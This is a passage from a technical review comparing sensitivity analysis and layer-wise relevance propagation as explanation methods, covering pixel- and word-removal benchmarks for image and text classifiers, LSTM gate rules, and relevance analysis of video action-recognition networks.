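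More surprisingly, the method in the last row, which combines the squared gradient of SA with the noisy copies of SmoothGrad, did far better than chance on all three collections. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, was no better than a single gradient and sometimes worse. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful versions seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image, but they could not explain why.

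ROAR may score such compact heatmaps better for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can infer scattered missing pixels but not a missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. If blurring a heatmap improves its result, the test is partly measuring the shape of the removed area.

Retraining also means that ROAR measures which pixels carry information about the class, while a heatmap is supposed to show which of them one particular network used. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, though the feet would have served just as well. A faithful heatmap highlights the beak. Once the beak is removed, the new network learns to use the feet, accuracy stays high, and the heatmap scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant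 features are gone, and they remove pixels in several stages for this reason, but this does not change what ROAR measures.

### Better ways to fill the gaps

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. If all the removed pixels are replaced with the same colour, their outline remains visible and can reveal the class. In their example, a network has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap leads to the removal of the object, but the new network can still use the position of the hole to classify the image. Accuracy then stays high, so the good heatmap gets a poor score.

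Rong and colleagues tested how much information leaks in practice by training a network on only the outlines of the pixels removed from images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They make the gaps hard to see by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Since some neighbours may be missing too, this gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses this filling without retraining the network.

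They judged the filling by whether different versions of the test ranked the same eight methods similarly. They measured this with rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
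| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining therefore made little difference once the gaps were less visible. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. But agreement between versions doesn't prove that they are right, since they could share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the preference for blurry heatmaps in ROAD too. Rong and colleagues didn't test SA or LRP, but they did test variants of integrated gradients and of guided backpropagation, which combines the ReLU treatments of SA and deconvolution.

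Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapt the network to missing patches instead. They continue training it on photographs, half of which have one randomly chosen patch blanked out. The patch is chosen independently of the class and the heatmap, so its position doesn't reveal the class, and the same network can be used to test every method. They then delete one patch at a time, record the drop in the class score, and compare the patches' ranking by drop with their ranking in the heatmap.

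The extra training hardly affected ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch deleted, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%, so some of the original drop had come from the network's unfamiliarity with deleted patches. The 23 methods included SA and a version of LRP for transformers, a different type of network. Signed scores often did better than absolute ones, contrary to what Hooker and colleagues had found. This makes sense for a test that compares signed drops, because a patch whose removal raises the score should rank last. The drawbacks are that the test doesn't account for combinations of patches and that the network being explained differs slightly from the original.

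### How the setup changes the ranking

All these tests require the experimenter to make choices. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) examined how much those choices matter. They tested 40 setups, combining five ways of filling gaps with four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. The simplest filling was the average colour, and the most elaborate came from a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content. In each setup, the researchers ranked SA, LRP, integrated gradients and several other methods on 100 ImageNet photographs.

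The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant patches were removed first and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could choose the setup in which it wins. How the gaps were filled had the largest effect on how well the network still recognised the image. The version of the network also mattered, as one of the two had learned during training to ignore blank patches and still recognised heavily covered images that the other could not.

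They solve this by removing patches in both orders. They calculate the average class probability while removing the least relevant patches first, then subtract the average while removing the most relevant first. A good heatmap should make the first average high and the second low. The difference, called the symmetric relevance gain, is zero for a random heatmap and has a theoretical maximum of 1. With this measure, the number of different rankings fell to 7, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

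| Method | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same filling as in the test | 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| SA with noisy copies | 0.30 |
| SA | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input, absolute values | 0.19 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 |

This is better evidence for LRP than the 2015 and 2017 results because it doesn't depend on a single way of removing pixels. LRP also ranked above SA in all four setups that Blücher and colleagues use to illustrate the disagreement, while integrated gradients ranged from first to last place. However, the test is not fully independent, because Blücher belongs to the machine learning group at TU Berlin, where researchers had helped develop LRP. Even when both orders are used, the result can in principle still depend on the filling. In the toy network, the same calculation with class scores gives −1.25 for SA and 1.25 for LRP-0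 if the inputs are replaced with zero, but 1 for SA and 0 for LRP-0 if they are replaced with −1.

More recent work keeps the test but treats it as one measure among several. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the area under the pixel-flipping curve as a check on whether an explanation found the relevant features. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) caution that most such measures were designed for ordinary photographs and may not suit satellite images. They therefore examined ten measures on five explanation methods, including LRP.

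### Whether removal is a fair test of sensitivity

SA predicts the effect of small changes, but the perturbation test makes large ones. One could equally design a test that suits SA by changing each pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction lowers the score. The drop would be proportional to the absolute derivative, so the SA order would do best by definition. LRP would do worse, but nobody would conclude that it had failed to explain the prediction. Higgs and colleagues found the same pattern with the Lorenz-63 system.

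*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) accordingly defines AOPC narrowly, as a test of whether a heatmap's order agrees with the model's behaviour under the particular perturbations used. On this reading, SA's low AOPC shows that SA is a poor guide to which regions a network needs for its prediction, but it is not evidence that SA's scores are wrong. The test is fair for the many people who look at a saliency map to find those regions.

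However, the difference between the two questions can't fully explain why LRP beats SA. If it did, gradient × input should also beat SA, because it too estimates contributions to the output. In the comparison by Blücher and colleagues, gradient × input scored much worse, at 0.05 against 0.25 for SA. Gradient × input gives the same relevance scores as LRP-0 in ReLU networks, so the LRP heatmaps that scored 0.35 must have come from other rules. LRP's lead over SA on deep networks therefore seems to depend not just on dividing up the output but also on rules that suppress gradient noise.

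## Text classifiers and the relevance of words

Researchers also compared SA and LRP on text by removing words. A network takes numbers as input, so they first had to convert the scores for those numbers into scores for words.

### From class scores to words

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to text, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups on subjects such as medicine, space and motorcycles. Their network predicted which group a post came from.

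The network represents each word by an embedding, which is a list of 300 numbers. A separate model, word2vec, had learned these embeddings by predicting words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. A post becomes a table with 300 rows and one column per word, up to a limit of 400 words.

The convolutional layer slides 800 filters along the text. Each filter covers two neighbouring words, represented by 600 numbers, and produces one activation per position. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest activation in the whole post, which measures how well the best match fits, and discards its position. The last layer computes the 20 class scores as weighted sums of the 800 pooled values.

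LRP works backwards through the same steps. It first divides the class score among the pooled values, using a version of the epsilon rule that also spreads the bias evenly over the inputs. With winner-take-all pooling, it then assigns each filter's relevance to the position of that filter's highest activation. In the convolutional layer, it divides this relevance among the 600 numbers under the filter at that position. Finally, it adds up the 300 scores of each word.

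SA reaches the same positions as LRP and scores each word by summing its 300 squared derivatives. Both methods give a score of zero to any word that no winning filter covers.

An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the word scores differ. Suppose that the gradient is (3, −1) at two positions in a post, and that the words there have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 1). SA gives both words a score of 3² + (−1)² = 10. LRP-0, which equals gradient × input in this kind of network if we ignore biases, gives the first word 3 and the second −4. The first word supports the class and the second opposes it, but their SA scores are the same because SA depends on the word only through the gradient.

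### A post about motion sickness in space

Arras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a post about astronauts who get motion sickness. It comes from the space group, and the network classified it correctly, but they also computed explanations for two other groups, medicine and motorcycles. (Samek and colleagues, in their 2017 overview, describe the post as one that the network assigned to medicine, which doesn't match the original paper.)

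For the medicine group, both methods highlight "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". LRP also marks "ride", "astronauts" and "Shuttle" in blue, as evidence against medicine. SA gives "ride" a small positive score for medicine, which a reader could mistake for supporting evidence.

The two methods agree more often than this example suggests. In a longer paper, *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) compared the methods' word rankings on 1,165 posts. SA and LRP chose the same top word in 81.9% of posts, the same top two in 42.6% and the same top four in only 4.0%. When the researchers listed the highest-scoring words for a topic across all posts, they saw no difference in quality between the methods.

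The longer paper also explains a linear classifier that works on word counts, weighted so that rare words count more. It was just as accurate as the networks:

| Model | Accuracy on test posts |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 80.10% |
| Network with one-word filters | 79.79% |
| Network with two-word filters | 80.19% |
| Network with three-word filters | 79.75% |

The LRP heatmaps showed that two equally accurate models can rely on very different evidence. For the medicine group, the linear classifier gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of", and it treated "sickness" and "distress" as evidence against medicine. It couldn't use "weightlessness" as evidence for the space group because the word never occurred in the training posts. The network could, because the word's embedding resembles those of other words about space.

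### Deleting words

Arras and colleagues adapted the perturbation test to text. They deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero and recorded the accuracy instead of the class score that AOPC uses. The preprint of the longer paper, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), describes three experiments on 4,963 test posts of at least 100 words, with up to 50 deletions per post:

1. In posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the true class first. Accuracy should fall.
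2. In misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true class first. Accuracy should rise, because these words ought to be the ones that misled the network.
3. In misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the highest scores for the wrongly predicted class first. Accuracy should rise here too.

In their overview, Samek and colleagues report only on the 4,154 correctly classified posts. The shorter 2016 paper lists the other 809 separately.

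Deleting words by LRP score had the largest effect in all three experiments and with all three filter sizes. SA did clearly better than random deletion in the first experiment but worse in the second. Most of the words with the lowest SA scores scored exactly zero, the minimum, because no winning filter covered them, and deleting them hardly changed anything. A low SA score therefore means that a word has little effect, not that it is evidence against the class.

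The second experiment therefore mainly demonstrates that SA has no negative scores, rather than comparing the methods. The first and third are fairer because they use only the top of each ranking. Even in those experiments, replacing words with zeros favours LRP, as it does in a linear model. The match is not perfect, because when a word selected by max-pooling is removed, max-pooling selects the filter's next-best position, which neither method takes into account.

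### Document summary vectors

Arras and colleagues also used the scores to summarise whole posts. They multiplied each word's embedding by the word's relevance and added up the results:

dᵢ = Σₜ Rₜ · xᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the i-th number in the embedding of word t, and Rₜ is the word's relevance. The resulting document summary vector has 300 numbers, like the embedding of a single word. A finer version uses each number's own relevance Rᵢₜ instead of the word's total. This helps with words that have several meanings, because it keeps mainly the parts of the embedding that mattered for the prediction.

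The explanatory power index measures how well summary vectors group posts by topic, as they should if the scores identify the words that carry the topic. Arras and colleagues computed a vector for each test post, using the model's predicted class, and scaled all vectors to the same length. They then assigned each post in one half of the set the most common topic among the posts with the most similar vectors in the other half. The index is the accuracy of these assignments, averaged over ten random splits, with the number of neighbours that gave the best result.

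| Weights in the summary vector | Index |
|---|---|
| Two-word network, LRP for each number | 0.8076 |
| Two-word network, SA for each number | 0.7993 |
| Two-word network, LRP for each word | 0.7847 |
| Two-word network, SA for each word | 0.7767 |
| Embeddings weighted by TFIDF | 0.6816 |
| Linear classifier, LRP | 0.7978 |
| Linear classifier, SA | 0.7837 |
| Word counts weighted by TFIDF | 0.7592 |

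TFIDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in a post but rare elsewhere, without using a classifier. LRP and SA both beat it by a wide margin, but the gap between them is less than one percentage point for the network. Arras and colleagues found that LRP's lead over TFIDF was statistically significant, but they did not report testing LRP against SA for significance. The network's lead over the linear classifier was significant only at the more lenient 10% level.

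The index also has a weakness that may explain why so many results lie near 0.80. The relevance scores depend on the class the model predicted, so the summary vectors, unlike the TFIDF vectors, contain information about the prediction. A vote that only recovered the prediction would be right about 80% of the time, because that is the models' accuracy. A high index therefore shows that a summary separates the topics well, but it is weak evidence that the scores identify the words the model used.

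### Networks with gates

Convolutional filters see only a few words at a time. A recurrent network instead reads a text word by word and keeps a memory, which it updates at every step. The most common type for text at the time was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Its memory c changes as follows:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

The candidate gₜ is new information from the current word. For each word, the network computes a forget gate fₜ and an input gate iₜ, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate determines how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate determines how much of the candidate to add. A third gate controls how much of the memory the network passes on.

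The earlier LRP rules divide a neuron's relevance according to the terms of a sum, but a product has no such terms. If a gate of 0.25 multiplies a candidate of 0.8, the result is 0.2, and it is not obvious how much of that is due to each factor, because the result would be zero if either were zero.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance to the signal (the candidate or the old memory) and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect by setting the size of the product. Suppose the old memory contributes 0.6 to the new memory, and the candidate, with a value of 0.8 and a gate of 0.25, contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The candidate then gets a quarter of the new memory's relevance. With the gate fully open, it would contribute 0.8 and get 57%.

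*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) later justified the rule with deep Taylor decomposition. A gate's sigmoid function never reaches zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only if the signal is zero. The nearest root point therefore differs from the actual input only in the signal, and the gate's term in the Taylor expansion is zero. The derivation isn't exact for ordinary LSTMs because the signal passes through tanh, whose curve a first-order expansion doesn't fully capture.

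They also show that relevance can fade as it passes back to earlier words, because it goes through a forget gate at every step. If every forget gate is 0.9, a word 20 steps back gets only about 12% of the relevance it would get with the gates fully open. In the simplified LSTM they analyse, this fading accurately reflects how the network works, because the word's contribution to the memory has shrunk by the same factor.

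Other researchers proposed dividing the relevance between gate and signal in proportion to their values. This can fail badly when the signal is negative. With a gate of 0.6 and a signal of −0.5, the values sum to 0.1, so the gate receives six times the available relevance and the signal receives minus five times. Another proposal was to give half to each.

Studies seem to disagree about how well LRP works on LSTMs because they treat gates differently. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did poorly on an LSTM, but they used ordinary backpropagation for the products. Arras and colleagues object that this violates conservation, so the result is weak evidence about LRP with a suitable rule. Attention-based language models also contain products, and in *Contrast-CAT*, a 2025 paper on explaining text classifiers built on these models, two LRP variants do worse than the new method it proposes.

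### Sentiment in film reviews

Arras and colleagues tested their rule on an LSTM that processes each sentence forwards and backwards and rates its sentiment on a five-point scale, from very negative to very positive. The model correctly classified 46.3% of the sentences in a collection of film reviews, and 82.9% when the only options were positive and negative.

The heatmaps again differ mainly in sign. When the researchers looked for evidence that a sentence was very negative, SA gave fairly high scores to "thrilling" and "must-see", while LRP marked them as evidence against that class. The ten words with the highest SA scores for "very positive" included "broken-down" and "mournfully". LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall".

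LRP scores for negations depended on the words that followed. When explaining the "very negative" class, LRP treated "n't" or "not" as supporting evidence before words like "funny" and as opposing evidence before words like "horrible". This difference fits the meaning of the sentences, and a fixed score for each word could not show it.

The researchers then deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. As with the newsgroup posts, LRP had the largest effect, and SA did worse than random deletion on misclassified sentences.

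Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, extended the comparison to alternative gate rules and other methods. They removed up to three words per sentence and scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion 100. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the class falls. Occlusion should do very well because it is almost the same procedure as the test.

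| Method | Highest scores first, correctly classified | Lowest scores first, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| SA | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

The choice of gate rule mattered more than the choice between LRP and SA. With a rule that splits relevance equally, LRP was no better than chance at finding the words that supported a class. The table also shows that LRP differs from gradient × input in networks with gates. In this test, the researchers deleted words from the sentence, but setting the embeddings to zero gave similar results, so LRP's lead does not depend on using zero as the replacement.

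### Tests without deletion

Deleting words often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and a network may react to that rather than to the loss of a particular word. Arras and colleagues therefore also trained tiny LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. If the network subtracts the second number from the first, the relevance of the first should rise with its value, and the relevance of the second should fall as its value rises. With the signal-only rule, the correlations between relevance and value were 0.985 for the first number and −0.993 for the second. Gradient × input gave about the same correlations, but the proportional rule gave only 0.03 and −0.08. Occlusion assigned just a quarter of its relevance to the two numbers, perhaps because the network had not been trained on sequences with one of them missing.

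In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) devised two tests for real language. For the first, they shuffled the sentences of many documents and joined them in groups of ten, so each sentence stays intact but the text as a whole makes no sense. When a network assigns such a hybrid document to a class, the word that the explanation method scores highest should come from a document of that class.

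The second test leaves the text unchanged. A network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb agrees with "link", so an explanation should give that word the highest score, even though "editor" is closer to the verb. Poerner and colleagues count how often the explanation scores the right word highest when the network's prediction is correct.

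| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts, convolutional network | Hybrid newsgroup posts, LSTM | Subject of the verb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Gradient × input | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SA | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| LIMSSE | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

These results, from a Munich group that had no part in developing LRP, confirm that LRP finds relevant words better than SA. The group's own method, LIMSSE, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for thousands of short snippets of the text. It did best on most hybrid documents but poorly on verbs, because a snippet of at most six words is often too short to contain both the subject and the place where the verb will come.

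With the LSTM, SA was barely better than chance on the hybrid posts. In the verb test, always choosing the last word before the verb would have scored 0.66, slightly more than SA. Poerner and colleagues suspect that SA does badly because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. This is particularly harmful in a hybrid document, which is full of words that favour other classes.

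Both tests can give faithful explanations lower scores than they deserve. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history are", "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural, although it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues argue that the comparison between methods remains valid despite such cases. They are more doubtful about using human judgments as the standard. In one post, LRP highlighted the surname "Kolstad", which the human annotator had not marked. The name appeared 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in the electronics group, so the network had probably learned to use it.

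On the convolutional network, LRP and gradient × input had the same score, as the theory predicts for the epsilon rule, and both beat SA. With image classifiers, gradient × input had done much worse than SA. One likely reason for the difference is depth, since little gradient noise can build up in a network with a single convolutional layer. Another possible reason is that a zero embedding is a fairly natural way to represent a missing word, while a zero pixel is still a colour.

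## Human action recognition in video

An explanation of a video can show when as well as where the evidence for a class appeared. Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain*, used LRP to do this for a classifier that names the action in a short clip. The classifier was a linear model applied to hand-designed motion features, not a deep network, and followed a method that Kantorov and Laptev had described in *Efficient feature extraction, encoding and classification for action recognition*.

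### A classifier that sees only motion

To save space, a compressed video file stores many frames as changes from other frames. For each block of 16 by 16 pixels, it records a motion vector, which gives the distance and direction the block has moved. The encoder chooses these vectors to keep the file small, so they may not match the real movement. On a synthetic video with known motion, however, Kantorov and Laptev found that the vectors had the wrong direction in 28% of places, about the same as two standard methods of estimating motion (29% and 33%). Reading the vectors from the file is also much faster, and their features took less than a hundredth of the time of the method they were simplifying, with slightly lower accuracy.

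The classifier turns the motion vectors into a class score in three steps:

1. **Local descriptors.** It takes patches of 32 by 32 pixels and 15 frames, divides each into 12 cells and counts how many vectors in each cell point in each of eight directions or show no motion. It adds similar counts for how the motion changes from one place to the next. A video of 640 by 480 pixels yields about 300 descriptors per frame.
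2. **Fisher vector.** Longer clips have more descriptors, so the classifier summarises them in a vector of fixed length. During training, it fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the descriptors, and each Gaussian represents a typical kind of local motion. For a new clip, it measures how the descriptors deviate from each Gaussian.
3. **Linear SVM.** A support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each number in the Fisher vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.

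The main part of the Fisher vector for Gaussian k is

uₖ = 1/(N√πₖ) · Σᵢ qₖᵢ · (xᵢ − μₖ)/σₖ

Here x₁ to x_N are the clip's descriptors, and qₖᵢ is the degree to which descriptor i belongs to Gaussian k, which has mean μₖ, spread σₖ and weight πₖ. A second part does the same for squared deviations. The classifier then replaces each number with the square root of its absolute value, keeps the original sign, and scales the vector to length 1.

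### From the score back to blocks and frames

Srinivasan and colleagues propagated the score back through all these steps. The SVM score is a sum, f = Σ_d w_d φ_d + b, so each dimension d of the Fisher vector can receive w_d φ_d plus an equal share of the bias. The square root changes each number separately, and the scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so relevance can pass through both unchanged, as it does through a ReLU.

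Each dimension was originally a sum with one term per descriptor, so LRP can divide its relevance among the descriptors as LRP-0 does among a neuron's inputs. Spreading each descriptor's total relevance over its patch gives a score for each block, and summing the block scores in a frame gives a score for the frame.

Two features of this classifier make the result less precise. The terms in uₖ are deviations from a mean, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel, which can produce large scores of opposite sign. Each patch also lasts 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second, so if its relevance is spread evenly over those frames, a sudden movement looks longer than it was.

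On HMDB51, a collection of clips showing 51 kinds of action, Srinivasan and colleagues found that a few frames often contributed most of the evidence for the predicted class. Samek and colleagues describe a clip that the classifier correctly labelled "sit-up". LRP assigned most of the relevance to blocks around the upper body, and the frames in which the person was moving up or down scored higher than the others.

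This explanation is sensible, but the example is a weak test of LRP. The classifier received only motion features, and in a sit-up the upper body moves most. A map of the motion vectors' lengths, computed without the classifier, might have looked similar. Samek and colleagues also reported no SA heatmaps or perturbation test for video, so their evidence that LRP explains better than SA comes from images and text.

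### Relevance at the edges of a clip

*Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to apply deep Taylor decomposition to a neural network for video. The network, C3D, uses three-dimensional convolutions, so its filters slide through time as well as across the image. It was trained on the roughly one million YouTube videos in the Sports-1M collection to distinguish 487 sports, and it processes 16 frames at a time.

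Anders and colleagues explained the network's predictions for 1,000 test videos. In a clip of tumbling, the heatmap highlighted the athlete's hands, especially where they touched the trampoline, and not the trees behind. To study timing, they added up the relevance in each frame, divided it by the clip's total and averaged these shares over all videos. They then fitted a parabola to the 16 averages, one per frame. Positive curvature means that relevance is concentrated in the first and last frames, which they call the border effect. They also fitted a straight line to measure whether relevance rises or falls over the clip.

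| | Deep Taylor | SA | Deep Taylor, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | −0.0005 |
| Linear trend per frame | 0.0007 | −0.0012 | −0.0002 |
| Fitted share of an end frame | about 9% | 11–14% | 4–5% |
| Fitted share of a middle frame | about 4% | about 2% | about 7% |

The shares in the last two rows are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients. If all frames mattered equally, each would have a 6.25% share. In the untrained network, the middle frames have more relevance because they have more connections to the output. The network therefore learned the border effect, and it appears with two quite different methods.

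According to deep Taylor decomposition, later frames matter slightly more, while sensitivity analysis gives the opposite result. Anders and colleagues call the first pattern the lookahead effect. They found that it was strongest in clips from the beginning of a video, and they suspect that the network had learned to ignore opening titles. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only one of the two methods.

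They interpret the border effect as the network compensating for such short clips. To test this, they changed the step between the selected frames without retraining the network. The effect was strongest when they repeated a single frame 16 times, and it weakened as the step grew and the clip covered more time. When all the frames are identical, the extra relevance at the ends must come from how the trained network weights each position.

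Taking every second frame also raised the network's accuracy from 60% to about 61%, counting a prediction as correct if the true sport is among the top five guesses. The heatmap was useful for suggesting this simple change, but the gain is small and comes from the best of ten step sizes. If accuracy was measured on the same 1,000 videos, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. Longer steps reduced the border effect further but lowered accuracy again, so a weaker border effect doesn't in itself mean better predictions.

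### Separating motion from appearance

A heatmap for a three-dimensional network gives each pixel in each frame one score. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) object in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* that this score mixes appearance with motion. If a tennis racket is red in the heatmap, a viewer can't tell whether the network responded to its shape or its movement. Srinivasan's classifier did not have this problem because it had no information about appearance.

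Their solution is to explain each clip twice:

1. Compute the heatmap of the original clip for the predicted class.
2. Take one frame, repeat it until it fills a whole clip, and compute the heatmap for the same class. The frozen clip contains no motion, so this relevance should come from appearance alone.
3. Subtract the frozen heatmap from the original one at that frame, and treat the rest as relevance due to motion.
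4. Repeat this for every frame.

They tested this on a C3D network trained on UCF-101, a video dataset covering 101 kinds of action. In a clip of pull-ups, the original heatmap marked most of the scene as relevant, particularly the edges of objects. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on the man's head and torso at the highest and lowest points of the exercise, while the relevance of the metal frame and the video's watermark became negative. In a tennis serve, the ball and the player's upper body stood out.

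The method requires one additional prediction and backward pass for each frame, or 16 for a 16-frame clip. Hiley and colleagues also acknowledge that the result is only an approximation. LRP divides up the class score of the clip it explains, and the frozen clips have different scores. When the researchers froze four frames of the pull-up clip, the network predicted "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and twice "clean and jerk". The frozen frames nevertheless received more relevance for "pull-ups" than the same frames in the original clip, so the relevance without motion exceeded the total it was supposed to be part of. If a pixel has a relevance of 0.6 in the original clip and 0.8 in the frozen one, the method assigns −0.2 to motion, even if the motion supported the prediction.

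More fundamentally, a filter that responds to a swinging racket depends on both the racket's shape and its movement, just as a product depends on both of its factors. Subtraction therefore cannot determine how much of the filter's activation comes from each.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) reviewed the field and found very few explanation methods designed for video. It recommended developing such methods and making them fast enough for live use. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (Hiley, Preece and colleagues, 2020) replaced the earlier subtraction method with a quicker one called selective relevance. The paper criticised the earlier method for needing too much computation, producing negative scores and using frozen clips, which are unlike anything in the training data.

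Selective relevance needs only one heatmap. A filter measures how quickly the relevance at each pixel changes from frame to frame, and the method keeps only the pixels where the change exceeds four standard deviations. This adds about 0.5 to 1 millisecond to each explanation.

Hiley and colleagues evaluated the filter using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. For 1,010 UCF-101 videos, they calculated what percentage of the relevant pixels were moving. The filter raised this percentage from 27.8% to 41.1% for deep Taylor decomposition, and from 28.2% to 36.1% for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps by using gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. Guided backpropagation scored 47.5% without a filter, but its relevant areas overlapped with those of deep Taylor decomposition by only 2.8%, and the researchers doubted that it was faithful to the network.

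Optical flow can confirm that a heatmap highlights moving things, but not that the network used their movement. The filter has a similar problem. If the network recognises a racket by shape alone, the relevance at each pixel still changes as the racket passes, and the relevance of churning water can stay constant even if the network relies on the churning.

Hiley and colleagues also conclude that the network relied mostly on context, because the filter removed about 90% of the relevance under deep Taylor decomposition. That figure depends heavily on the threshold. In any set of numbers, at most one in sixteen can lie four or more standard deviations from the mean, so the filter discards most pixels whatever the network has learned. The conclusion may still be right, but changing the clips and measuring the effect on the class score would give better evidence.

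### How many frames a prediction depends on

In *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022) combined LRP with a test of this kind. They studied convolutional networks that compute a class score at every frame and average the scores. For each frame's score, they used the z-plus rule to find how much relevance every other frame received. They then subtracted a second heatmap, computed with the signs of the class's output weights reversed, to remove relevance that was not specific to the class. They defined a frame's range as the length of the shortest unbroken run of frames around it that contains 97.5% of the relevance.

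With 16 input frames, the I3D network had an average range of 6.6 frames on Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips showing 400 activities. The average was 8.2 frames on Something-Something, whose classes are ways of handling objects and can rarely be recognized from a single frame. Relevance was concentrated at the beginning and end on Kinetics but in the middle on Something-Something. The border effect is therefore not universal, although the two studies are not directly comparable, because Fan and colleagues spread their frames over the whole video, whereas Anders and colleagues used short excerpts.

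A longer range did not make a network more accurate. In one experiment, widening the filters from 3 to 7 frames increased the range from 8.0 to 13.4 frames, while accuracy went from 68.6% to 68.1%. Across 15 models, the correlation between range and accuracy was close to zero.

Fan and colleagues then checked whether the networks depended on so few frames. To compute each frame's score, they kept a window of frames around it and replaced the frames outside the window with copies of its first or last frame. Accuracy stopped improving once the window reached about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something, even for networks with 32 input frames. This supports the LRP result, since the networks evidently didn't need distant frames.

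Fan and colleagues also used LRP to choose a different window for each frame. Accuracy was about the same as with fixed windows of similar size, so the test confirms the average range but gives no evidence that LRP correctly identified which frames need more context. They did not compare LRP with SA.

### Tests on newer video models

The most thorough recent comparison concerns VideoMamba, which is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer. It divides the frames into small patches and processes them in sequence while updating a memory, much as an LSTM processes words. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, also called READ, with MambaLRP (a version of LRP for such models), integrated gradients and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The READ method calculates how much each patch contributes to the state of the memory when the classifier reads it.

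Their score is essentially the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues. They started with a blank clip and restored the most relevant parts first, which is equivalent to removing the least relevant parts first. Besides Kinetics and Something-Something, they used COIN, a collection of instructional videos.

| Method | Ranking whole frames: Something-Something | Kinetics | COIN | Ranking patches in all frames: Something-Something | Kinetics | COIN |
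|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |
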